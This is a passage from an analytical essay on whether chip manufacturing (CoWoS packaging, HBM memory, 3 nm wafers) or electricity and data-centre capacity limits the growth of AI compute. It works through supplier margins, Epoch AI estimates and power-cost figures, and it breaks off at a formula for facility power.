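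Demand for old chips is slightly better evidence. Newer chips do much more work per watt, and in Dean's figures the power needed per H100e falls by more than half between 2023 and 2027. If power were scarce and new chips plentiful, owners would replace their old chips to get more work from the same power. But even the A100, released in 2020, rents for more than it did in January. This suggests that new chips are hard to get, though it doesn't rule out a shortage of suitable buildings, because the latest racks draw 120–140 kW each and many older data halls probably can't power or cool them.

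### What profit margins can show

Suppliers' profit margins are a better test than rent because they separate the inputs that rent combines. In the example with 12 GW, one more gigawatt would power 710,000 idle chips. At $2.74 an hour, each chip earns $24,000 a year, so that gigawatt would bring in up to $17 billion a year in rent, while an extra chip would bring in nothing. Buyers would bid up the price of power and leave chips unsold. If chips were the limit instead, their price would rise and powered buildings would stay empty. The seller of the scarce input can charge far more than it costs to provide, while sellers of plentiful inputs have to compete on price.

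The margins of three companies in the chain show how profits changed over a year:

| Company | Measure | A year earlier | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chip design) | Gross margin | 73.4% | 74.8% |
| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | Gross margin | 59.5% | 66.4% |
| Nebius (chip rental) | Adjusted EBITDA as a share of revenue | −20% | 41% |

Chipmakers' rising profits are consistent with a shortage of chips. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of production, rose by seven percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Memory makers have probably gained even more. Samsung forecast an operating profit for the same quarter more than 780% higher than a year earlier, The Straits Times reports, and Dylan Patel said in March that the price of ordinary memory had roughly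 tripled.

The changes are more informative than the levels. Nvidia's margin was already above 73% a year earlier, and much of it presumably comes from having better chips and software than its rivals. It barely moved as rents rose, partly because Nvidia absorbed higher component costs on existing orders. Nebius's figure leaves out the cost of its chips wearing out, one of the company's largest costs. Some of its improvement must come from spreading overheads over more customers, since revenue grew more than fivefold in the year.

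A full test would compare these margins with those of companies that sell power equipment and data-centre space. The sums there are far smaller. The three largest turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion from gas turbines over five years, which is less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter. But a cheap input can still be scarce. Dylan Patel says that companies which reserved turbines early can now charge a premium for them, so scarcity has produced profits in power too. He also warns that companies in a fast-growing market can earn good margins even if that market is not the main bottleneck.

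The test is least reliable for companies that choose not to charge what buyers would pay. Dylan Patel says that ASML, despite its monopoly, has never raised the price of its EUV machines by more than their performance improved. He also said in March that TSMC wasn't raising its prices. If so, its higher margin may come mostly from running its factories closer to capacity. When a supplier holds its price down during a shortage, the profit goes to a company further along the chain, such as Nvidia, that charges what buyers will pay. High profits among chip companies are still good evidence that chips are scarce, but they can't show which production step is the bottleneck.

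## Which stage of chip manufacturing sets the limit?

An AI chip needs a logic wafer, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and a shortage of any one of them limits output. Logic wafers were probably the most plentiful of the three until the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only 10% of the logic wafers from 5 nm and 3 nm processes.

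These shares show how much AI chip production could have grown by taking capacity from other products. The four designers could have obtained ten times as many logic wafers in 2025 by outbidding every other buyer, but only 15% more packaging and 11% more HBM. To get more, they would have had to wait for suppliers to add capacity.

The imbalance is easier to see if each input's entire supply for 2025 goes into Nvidia B200s. At 17.5 finished chips per logic wafer, 12.5 per packaging wafer and about $3,500 of memory per chip (including losses), the ceilings are:

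| Input | World supply, 2025 | B200s it could have supported |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (5 nm and 3 nm) | 3.8 million | 67 million |
| CoWoS packaging wafers | about 645,000 | 8 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | 10 million |

Packaging sets the lowest limit, with memory close behind. The chips actually sold that year provided only as much computing power as about 4 million B200s, presumably because much of the packaging and memory went into weaker chips or into chips that Nvidia hadn't sold by December.

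### How Epoch AI measures the shares

Epoch AI estimates how much of each input the designers used and divides that by its estimate of the total supply. To estimate use, it multiplies its count of chips sold by the amount of material in each chip. It has to estimate supply differently for each input.

Epoch AI estimates the number of logic wafers produced by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer. TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity, the world total is about 445,000. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's output that quarter at 385,000. Epoch AI's figures were 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's throughout 2025, perhaps because Epoch AI assumes a constant price.

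TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. Capacity rose from about 37,500 wafers a month to 70,000 during 2025, so it averaged about 54,000 a month and totaled about 645,000 for the year.

Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because Micron, one of the three suppliers, has disclosed the size of the market, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To estimate the market's size in a single quarter, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share.

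Factories use up these inputs before the chips are sold, so the estimates have to assume a lag. An earlier Epoch AI data insight assumed 16 weeks between making the logic wafer and shipping the chip. It found that the four designers used about 12% of logic wafers and more than 90% of both packaging and HBM. The later data set's methodology uses 10 weeks, counted from the wafer's completion (one description of the data set says 12). With the longer lag, chips shipped in 2025 came from wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025, when world production was lower. Both versions imply that AI chips used roughly 400,000 logic wafers, so most of the difference between 12% and 10% comes from the estimate of total supply.

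Unsold chips also use up inputs. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and it had written off another 600,000–700,000 H20s after the US restricted their export in April. Nvidia's sales don't include these chips, so Epoch AI adds them from inventory records and press reports. It can't do this for Google and Amazon because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips, so it thinks it slightly underestimates the inputs used by those two companies.

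Epoch AI expresses the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, running the calculation 10,000 times with prices, yields and other inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. In about 5% of the runs, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, which is impossible, so the true share is unlikely to be much above 90%. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, which depend heavily on the assumed delays.

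### Packaging first, then memory

Packaging was the main limit in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC had just begun to expand a process that few products had needed before. Estimates of packaging capacity for 2026 and 2027 differ, and TSMC has confirmed none of them. Epoch AI expected 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites estimates of more than 106,000 in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives more than 130,000 for 2026 and 200,000 for 2027.

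| Date | CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (estimates) | 90,000–130,000 |
| 2027 (forecasts) | 200,000–227,000 |

AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a translated Taiwanese report, also gives 130,000 for the end of 2026, and a planned 260,000 for 2028. The source with the lower figure for 2026 has the higher one for 2027, so growth in 2027 could be from 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold.

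Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show the shortage moving from packaging to memory during 2025:

| Share used by the four designers | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC nearly doubled its capacity, while HBM supply tightened because each new chip needed much more of it. This helped raise Nvidia's share of the world's HBM from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. The last HBM figure in the table is uncertain because Epoch AI assigns most of Nvidia's year-end inventory to that quarter, but the direction of the change is clear.

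The four designers' share of supply can be below 100% even when none is left over. In late 2024, more than a third of HBM went to other buyers, largely because Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December alone. Those buyers were also making AI chips, so AI's share was much higher than the four designers' 64%.

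Nvidia can also be short of packaging while TSMC has spare capacity, because different chips need different kinds. Nvidia's Blackwell chips need CoWoS-L, a newer version of the process that joins several dies, while most other AI chips use the simpler CoWoS-S. In mid-2025, CoWoS-L remained scarce while unsold stocks of CoWoS-S were building up.

### Why 3 nm wafers ran short

In April 2025, Dean thought it "very unlikely" that wafer production would limit AI chips over the next three years. AI chips accounted for at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023. From that share, he calculated that AI would need no more than about 40% of capacity by 2027, even if AI chip production doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity. He expected packaging and HBM to limit growth in AI chip production to about 1.65-fold a year until 2027, and wafer production to limit it to about 1.25-fold a year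 after that.

Within a year, 3 nm wafers had sold out. Dylan Patel said in March 2026 that Google had gone back to TSMC for more TPUs after its AI products took off in late 2025. TSMC replied that it could perhaps provide another 5–10% for 2026 and that anything more would have to wait until 2027. Nvidia had secured most of the supply with earlier orders that it couldn't cancel.

Dean's forecast of AI's share was fairly accurate. Doubling 3% each year gives 12% in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 10%. But he was wrong to treat a small share as proof that wafers would remain plentiful.

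One problem is that he counted 5 nm and 3 nm wafers together, although a designer can't simply move a finished 3 nm design to a 5 nm line with free capacity. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm, and so will most of the processors and network chips that Nvidia sells alongside Rubin. Only 37% of the combined supply in 2025 was 3 nm, and Patel says most of that went to Apple.

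As packaging expanded, AI chips could also use more logic wafers. A B200 needs about 0.7 logic wafers for every packaging wafer. At the end of 2025, using the full packaging capacity of 70,000 wafers a month would have taken about 50,000 logic wafers a month, when the world was making about 360,000 a month at 5 nm and 3 nm. If Rubin has a similar ratio, the 200,000–227,000 packaging wafers a month forecast for 2027 would need 140,000–160,000 logic wafers, nearly all at 3 nm. TSMC's 3 nm output had reached up to 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026, according to *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026). AI chips would therefore need 80–90% of that output, leaving very little for Apple and other customers. This is consistent with a SemiAnalysis projection, cited by Patel's interviewer, that Nvidia alone would have more than 70% of 3 nm capacity by 2027.

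TSMC's results show the same concentration of demand. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm brought in 33% of its wafer revenue, 5 nm 28% and 2 nm 8%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). If wafers still provided about 85% of the company's total revenue, as they did at the end of 2025, 3 nm brought in about $13 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and 5 nm about $11 billion, barely changed from a year earlier.

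A weakness of Epoch AI's method is that its estimate depends on the assumed price per wafer. At $20,000 per wafer, $13 billion in revenue would mean about 218,000 wafers a month, well above Sohail's figure. At $25,000, it would mean 175,000. TSMC has probably both raised output since June and earned more per wafer. A forecaster who applies 2025 prices to 2026 revenue could overestimate supply by 25%.

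TSMC expects revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion in the fourth quarter, 58% more than a year earlier at the midpoint, according to Focus Taiwan. It is building more 3 nm factories, but the second Arizona plant, the extra Tainan plant and one in Japan will start volume production only in the second half of 2027 or in 2028. Until then, TSMC has to get most of its additional 3 nm wafers from existing sites. Toyo Keizai reports that it is running those sites more efficiently and moving capacity between processes.

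Apple's move from 3 nm to 2 nm will also help, since 2 nm is so far suitable only for phone chips, according to Patel. Zhang reports that TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. But Apple can't leave 3 nm faster than TSMC can build 2 nm lines, and Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that both processes and CoWoS were in short supply in September.

Packaging capacity is still tight, and TSMC is reportedly considering raising prices by 10–20%. Testing a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long as testing one from the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

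That is still much quicker than building a wafer factory. Packaging also has more potential suppliers. According to StatementDog, TSMC said in July that rivals would help its wafer business by packaging more chips, and GlobalFoundries has agreed to make one component of CoWoS from 2028. Packaging can easily limit output for a few quarters, but wafers are more likely to be the limit over two or three years.

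### The end of easy transfers from phones and PCs

AI chip production grew quickly at first partly because weak phone and PC sales had left the chip industry with spare capacity, so AI companies could buy more wafers without causing shortages for other customers. Patel says Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the leading HBM supplier. The spare capacity is gone, so additional capacity for AI has to come from new factories or from other customers who still want it.

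AI buyers are still taking memory capacity by paying more. The cost to phone makers is high because HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The 192 GB in a B200 uses as much area as 580–770 GB of ordinary memory, enough for about 50 to 60 iPhones with 12 GB each. Patel estimates that the cost of the memory in an iPhone has risen from about $50 to about $150.

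Apple can absorb part of that or pass it on, but makers of cheap phones have thinner margins. Patel said Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their output of low-end and mid-range models. SemiAnalysis expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* (2026) reports that phones and laptops have already become more expensive, and SK Hynix expects to supply less memory for both, according to ServerNews' *SK Hynix*.

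When phone sales fall, the memory freed for AI falls short of the drop in units, because sales fall first among cheap phones, which contain less memory. This source of supply is also limited. Consumer devices accounted for a little over half of memory demand in early 2026, and AI can't gain more than that share by displacing them.

Phone makers have given up much less capacity in logic. TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Chen reports that Apple and Nvidia still dominate its advanced capacity. Some of the rise is probably seasonal, since Apple launches new iPhones in September, but phone makers still don't appear to be giving up their wafers. A forecaster who assumes that AI can take most of the world's 3 nm output should explain which customers will give it up, and when.

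### The memory shortage

SK Hynix said in October 2026 that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030. It has long-term contracts covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). It signed these contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026). The same report says that the company has sold all of its HBM and other DRAM through 2029. That claim is hard to reconcile with the contract figure unless it counts looser commitments as sales, so the contract figure is safer to use.

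Memory chips were in short supply in 2026. The memory maker SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion) in the third quarter, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and 80% of it was operating profit. The company couldn't have quadrupled its output in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices.

Memory suppliers can't raise output quickly because they have nowhere to put new equipment. Patel says clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, are the tightest limit on memory in 2026 and 2027, ahead of EUV machines. Micron has bought a Taiwanese factory, which made older kinds of chips, just for the space. SK Hynix has broken ground on an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, but volume production there won't start until the third quarter of 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *記憶體缺貨到2030年！SK海力士擴產不怕變過剩 揭「這次不一樣」*.

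These construction times make a shortage through 2027 very likely, if demand holds up. The forecast of a shortage in 2029 and 2030 is much weaker, because factories started now will be running by then. SK Hynix also gains when customers believe the forecast, because they sign longer contracts. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, argues that the industry's old cycle of shortage and glut has changed. He expects any downturn to be gentle because suppliers now tailor HBM to each customer and can anticipate demand. But tailored memory is harder to sell to someone else, and Nvidia alone took more than two thirds of the world's HBM in 2025. If Nvidia cut its orders, the downturn could be as sharp as in earlier cycles. Investors have doubts too. Memory shares fell sharply shortly before SK Hynix's announcement, after the Chinese company CXMT said it was adopting a new memory design.

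### Which output to count

Counting finished AI chips works for estimating existing compute, but a forecast has to start from an earlier stage of manufacturing, and the right stage depends on the year.

World output of advanced logic wafers would have been a poor proxy in 2025. It grew about 1.5-fold, while newly installed AI compute grew 2.7-fold. The gap arises partly because chips improved and partly because AI took a larger share of the wafers:

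growth in AI's use of an input = growth in its supply × growth in AI's share

For logic wafers, 1.5 × 1.4 gives 2.2 (using unrounded figures). For HBM, supply grew 1.9-fold and AI's share rose from 66% to 90%, so AI's use grew 2.6-fold, close to the growth in compute. AI's share can't rise by that much again, so if HBM supply doubles in a later year, AI's use can grow at most 2.2-fold. Forecasts that extend the 2.6-fold trend will soon exceed the world's total HBM supply.

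HBM supply should be measured in gigabytes rather than dollars from 2026 onwards. Dollars worked reasonably well while prices were fairly stable, but SK Hynix's revenue now reflects price more than how many chips its memory can serve. Forecasters should also track total DRAM output, since memory makers can convert ordinary memory lines to HBM.

For 2026 and 2027, the safest approach is to calculate how many chips packaging, HBM and 3 nm wafers could each support, and take the lowest number. The wafer figure should include only the wafers that AI chip designers can get. If 3 nm output is 175,000 wafers a month and yields are similar to the B200's, a 40% share would support about 15 million large chips a year, and a 70% share about 26 million. From 2028, packaging will probably matter less because suppliers can expand it faster, so forecasts should be based mainly on DRAM and on logic wafers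 at 3 nm and below. By then, AI's share of those wafers could matter as much as the number of factories, but it is much harder to predict because it depends on what Apple and other customers will pay.

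## When have electricity and data centres been the tighter limit?

Epoch AI concluded in its 2024 study of AI scaling that electricity would probably be the first limit training runs reach by 2030, with chip manufacturing second. Since then, a think tank, a trade publication and the head of Microsoft have named electricity as the main obstacle to more AI computing. If that is true worldwide, a count of chips overstates the usable compute.

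### How power came first in 2024

Epoch AI calculated the power available for AI by subtracting the needs of ordinary computing from total US data-centre capacity. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, in line with forecasts by utilities and analysts, they would have about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company could put about a quarter of that 30 GW, or 8 GW, into one training run.

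The capacity left for AI depends heavily on how fast total capacity grows. If total capacity grew 10% a year, only 11 GW would be left for AI, compared with nearly 60 GW at 20%. Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 30% achievable, so its range for the largest run was 2 to 45 GW.

It projected that chip manufacturers could supply about 100 million H100e for a single training run, with a range of 20 to 400 million. Power would allow a run of between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and chips would allow between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰. These ranges overlap heavily, so it was always uncertain which limit was tighter.

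It also depended on the cautious assumption that the power supply wouldn't grow beyond existing forecasts, because Epoch AI didn't know how fast it could grow if AI companies paid for it. Epoch AI added that power might be the more flexible of the two limits, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has grown quickly before. US gas plants alone added a net 250 GW between 2000 and 2010. A later forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, was much higher. They expected US AI capacity to pass 50 GW by 2030, according to T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand*.

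### One training run and the world's supply

The 8 GW limit applies to one job run by one company in one country, whereas a limit on world supply would have to hold for every company, country and kind of work.

Training runs are the hardest kind of AI work to power because the chips have to keep exchanging results, so developers prefer to put them in one place. Epoch AI thought a single campus could reach 1–5 GW by 2030. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) says that the largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW and that frontier training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade.

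Developers can get around this by splitting a training run between distant sites. Epoch AI imagined data centres on an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre. Each exchange of results would take at least 0.11 seconds, which allows up to 240 million exchanges in 300 days. With 60 million tokens processed between exchanges, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the size Epoch AI projected for 2030. The links would have to carry a huge amount of data, but extra fibre costs little compared with the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Sevilla and Troynikov sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites in October 2025, though they expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

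Inference is easier to spread across sites than training, because each copy of a model needs only a small part of a data centre. A shortage of 5 GW sites would limit the largest training run long before it limited the total amount of compute.

Epoch AI's ranking also compared American power with the whole world's chips. If one training run could get 26% of all AI chips, the share Epoch AI used for power, then 100 million H100e for the run would imply about 380 million worldwide. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling needs 1.7 kW, and Epoch AI expected efficiency to improve fourfold by 2030. Even if every chip reached that level, the world would need about 160 GW for AI, more than five times the 30 GW that the study allocated to AI in the United States.

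In 2024, plans for power were far behind plans for chips. A forecast based on chip output assumes that power companies and data-centre builders will catch up. This gap is a better argument against using chip production to measure supply than the ranking is, because it concerns total supply.

### Chips waiting for buildings

The best-known evidence that electricity and data centres lagged behind chip supply comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In a podcast released around the start of November 2025, he said that a company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem at the time. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that Microsoft was short of "warm shells", meaning empty buildings with power and everything else that servers need, rather than chips. He complained that Microsoft couldn't finish buildings fast enough in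 places close to power.

Nadella had little reason to invent this, since it is awkward for a cloud company to admit, but the quoted passage includes no number of chips. Epoch AI's sales data can be used to estimate a rough upper bound for the whole industry. About 4.5 million of the 20 million H100e ever sold were sold in the last quarter of 2025. If all of these had still been in storage at the end of the year, the stock of chips in use would have been 22% smaller than the total sold. The true gap was probably well below that, unless many buyers kept chips in storage for more than three months.

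Others made broader claims. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, made the same claim without limiting it to one country when it titled a June 2026 analysis *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*.

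The DIGITIMES argument is narrower than its title suggests. At that month's industry conferences, the concern had shifted from whether enough electricity existed to whether it could arrive on time, be clean, and keep a site carbon-free around the clock. Of these, only late delivery would hold up a company that was willing to burn gas. DIGITIMES also reported that developers were moving to *behind-the-meter* generation, which means producing power on site instead of drawing it from the grid. This move is a sign of a real shortage of grid connections, but it also gives companies a way around that shortage.

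Roland Berger's *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers* (2026) divides the problem into getting a connection to the site and handling the power inside the building. The second part gets less attention. Many older data halls probably can't handle today's racks even with a good grid connection, and Dylan Patel says that a coming design will draw almost a megawatt per rack, seven or eight times as much. (Roland Berger, a consultancy, was addressing the makers of cooling equipment, who would profit from solving this.)

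A weaker version of the argument compares growth rates. A course page at Stanford University lists energy capacity growing at 15% a year and chip production at 45%, and concludes that energy is the binding constraint. The page credits Epoch AI's estimates, but Epoch AI's 2024 study used the 15% rate for all US data centres, most of which did no AI work. In that study, 15% growth in the total allowed AI's power use to grow by 47% a year, slightly faster than the course page's 45% for chips. AI's power use can grow faster than the total supply while its share of the total is rising, as its use of logic wafers did.

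The waiting times for equipment are more persuasive. These come from Epoch AI's 2024 study and from a newsletter it published in December 2025:

| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| New transmission line | about 10 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | about 5 years |
| Large combined-cycle gas turbine, from order to operation | 3–4 years |
| Smaller simple-cycle gas turbine, from order to operation | 18–24 months |
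| Electrical transformer | up to 2 years |

The five-year wait applies to companies that want to add power to the grid. Data centres that want to draw power from it join a different queue, but the two are connected because a utility that can't add plants or lines has less power to offer new customers.

Workers are scarce too. Patel's interviewer said that about 5,000 people were building a 1.2 GW data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 workers. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. Patel, who is not generally worried about power, agreed that labour was a very large constraint. He expects builders to reduce it by ordering complete sections of data centres, with the power, cooling and racks already connected, from factories in Asia.

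### Local delay or a cap on the total?

Most of this evidence concerns particular companies, regions or countries. When a grid operator in Virginia makes a company wait for power, the company can build in Texas, rent from someone who already has a data centre, or leave the chips to another buyer. The delay reduces the world's total computing power only if nobody else can run the chips sooner.

Microsoft, for example, was short of data centre buildings and responded partly by using another company's. According to Patel, the cloud company Nebius is running ship engines to power a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey.

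The world has no shortage of electricity itself. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's total, and AI-focused ones used about a third of that, according to Our World in Data. China alone connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. That is many times the power that all the world's AI chips need.

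But chips can't go wherever there is power. US export controls keep the best ones out of China, so its spare electricity does little for the owners of Nvidia chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States as of May 2025, and warns that limits on grid capacity, permits and public acceptance there are tightening. A general US shortage of power or data centres would therefore reduce world compute until data centres could be built elsewhere. Gulf states are offering energy and money to attract them, and Patel mentions fast construction in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. Those places could eventually house the chips that the United States can't, though probably not within a few months.

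Power constraints also vary by region within the United States. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, which reports on advice to the US energy secretary, regions with weak transmission may not be able to serve large new sites on time. A local shortage matters less when work can move, and the advisers note that companies can send some inference work to regions where the grid is less busy because many users won't notice the extra distance.

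The largest data centres have kept up with the supply of chips so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single AI data centre has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024. The computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, but each unit of computing power needs less electricity than before, so the chips' demand for electricity has grown only about 1.8-fold a year. Record-breaking sites may not be typical. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW running in April 2026 out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029, which could mean delays or only that most of the work was scheduled for later.

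Chip sales also give some evidence that buildings did not cap the world total for long. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year after Nadella's remark, whereas a lasting shortage of buildings would have forced buyers to cut their orders. Buyers might order chips a few months before their buildings are ready, but they are unlikely to keep doubling their purchases, because chips lose value in storage.

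Buildings and power seem to have been the tighter limit for Microsoft in late 2025, and for parts of several other cloud companies' capacity in early 2026, when Patel was reporting data-centre delays. The evidence that buildings and power limited the whole world's compute for any length of time is much weaker.

### What power costs

Buyers can pay extra to get power quickly because it is a small share of the total cost. Estimates of that share have changed since 2024.

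In its scaling study, Epoch AI estimated what AI developers would spend if they had to pay for all the power plants they needed. An H100 cost about $30,000 and required 1.7 kW. Building gas generation for it would cost up to $4,000, assuming carbon capture, and the electricity would cost another $2,000. The total would be up to $6,000, or about 20% of the chip's price.

The $2,000 covers less than ten months of operation at the 17 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI considered. Over five years, the study's operating costs would be about $3,400 for an ordinary gas plant or $6,300 for one with carbon capture. Including construction, power would cost about 16% as much as the chip with an ordinary plant and 34% as much with carbon capture, so the 20% figure is reasonable as long as most plants don't use carbon capture.

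Epoch AI expected the share to double to 40% by 2030. By then a dollar would buy eight times as much computing power, and each unit of computing power would need a quarter of the electricity. A dollar's worth of chips would therefore draw twice as much power as before.

The newest figure is lower. Epoch AI has since modelled a data centre with 1 GW of IT power, full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, and puts its total cost at $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes grid electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 14% extra for cooling and other overheads, and average use of 71%. The annual electricity bill is then:

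1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = about $590 million

Electricity is 7% of the total, but that share depends on how long the computing hardware lasts. If it lasts only three years, the total rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls to 5%. With a seven-year life, the total is $7 billion and the share is 8%. Patel says that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to $1.50, which also puts power at about 7%.

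The cost of chips alone is a better base for comparison with the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), the December newsletter, puts the cost of power at roughly 10% of the cost of AI chips. That is half the 2024 figure, with no visible sign of a rise towards 40%. Much of the difference arises because the 2024 estimate assumed new gas plants with carbon capture, while the newest model assumes ordinary grid supply. A company that generates its own power will pay more than the model suggests.

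On-site generation can still be worth the extra cost. In Epoch AI's model, the costs other than electricity come to $7.9 billion a year, or about $660 million a month, and nearly all of them continue while the chips sit idle. Patel says on-site generation can cost as much as $3,500 per kilowatt, against $1,500 for a large combined-cycle plant. For 1.4 GW of generating capacity, enough for 1 GW of IT power at peak, the difference is $2.8 billion. A company that already had its chips would recover that amount if the more expensive generators started a little over four months sooner.

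AI companies can pay for power, but money may not help if the equipment is sold out or permits take years.

### Can the power arrive in time?

Epoch AI's December 2025 article is the fullest reply to the claim that power will hold AI back. Ho and colleagues point out that US electricity generation stayed flat for decades while inflation-adjusted prices barely changed. They infer that the country didn't expand generation because it didn't need more power, so its record is weak evidence of how fast it could build now. They then assume that US AI will need 100 GW by 2030 and look for ways to supply it.

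Gas is the largest source in the short run. GE Vernova plans to make 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens plans 22 GW a year until 2027 and more than 30 GW by 2028. Together, these plans come to about 250 GW worldwide from 2026 to 2030.

The US would get only part of that. American customers provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If turbines follow the same pattern, about 70 GW would go to the United States. Grid planners count on only about 80% of gas capacity at peak demand, which leaves less than 60 GW for AI and all other users. The article suggests that AI companies could buy other customers' turbine orders. They probably could, but that would leave less new power for other users.

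At the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, the US would install 200 GW of solar capacity in five years. Ho and colleagues divide that by five, to 40 GW, because the sun doesn't always shine. Adding the American share of the gas turbines brings the total to roughly 100 GW. AI won't get all of that, but its data centres already have some power, and the total leaves out Mitsubishi and the makers of smaller engines.

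Solar supply can grow quickly where developers can connect it. In Texas, maximum solar output rose from 4 GW to almost 30 GW between December 2020 and September 2025, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Midday power became so plentiful that its value fell from 93% of the day's highest price to 39%. Data centres also run at night, so they would need batteries or gas to make full use of solar power.

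The third source is power that the grid can already supply for most of the year. Utilities build for the hottest afternoons, and much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Data centres could use it if they agreed to cut back at the peaks. According to one estimate in the article, cutting their annual use by 0.25%, spread over about 85 hours, would make room for 76 GW of new demand, and cutting it by 1% would make room for 126 GW. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University report, probably the same research, for a figure of about 100 GW.

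These estimates are the most attractive in the reply, but also the least tested. Google has agreed to cut its electricity use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried this at close to 100 GW. When PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed that data centres accept cuts in emergencies, technology companies objected to being singled out. Ho and colleagues admit that the estimates may be too optimistic.

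Patel relies more on the variety of generators, and he did not change his view when his interviewer mentioned Elon Musk's complaint that waiting times for one turbine blade ran past 2030. He expects about half of the capacity added towards the end of the decade to be behind the meter. This can be done quickly, as when xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days. But Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis after the turbines arrived, and permits exist to prevent this kind of pollution.

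Ho and colleagues conclude that power constraints will add months, not years, to construction. That seems right for the decade as a whole, but in a forecast for a single year, even three months of extra delay can cut the stock of running chips by about a fifth.

### Electricity estimates built from chip counts

It would be useful to compare the power that AI chips need with the power they actually use. Unfortunately, most estimates of AI's electricity use start from the number of chips:

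facility power = number of chips × rated power per chip × overhead

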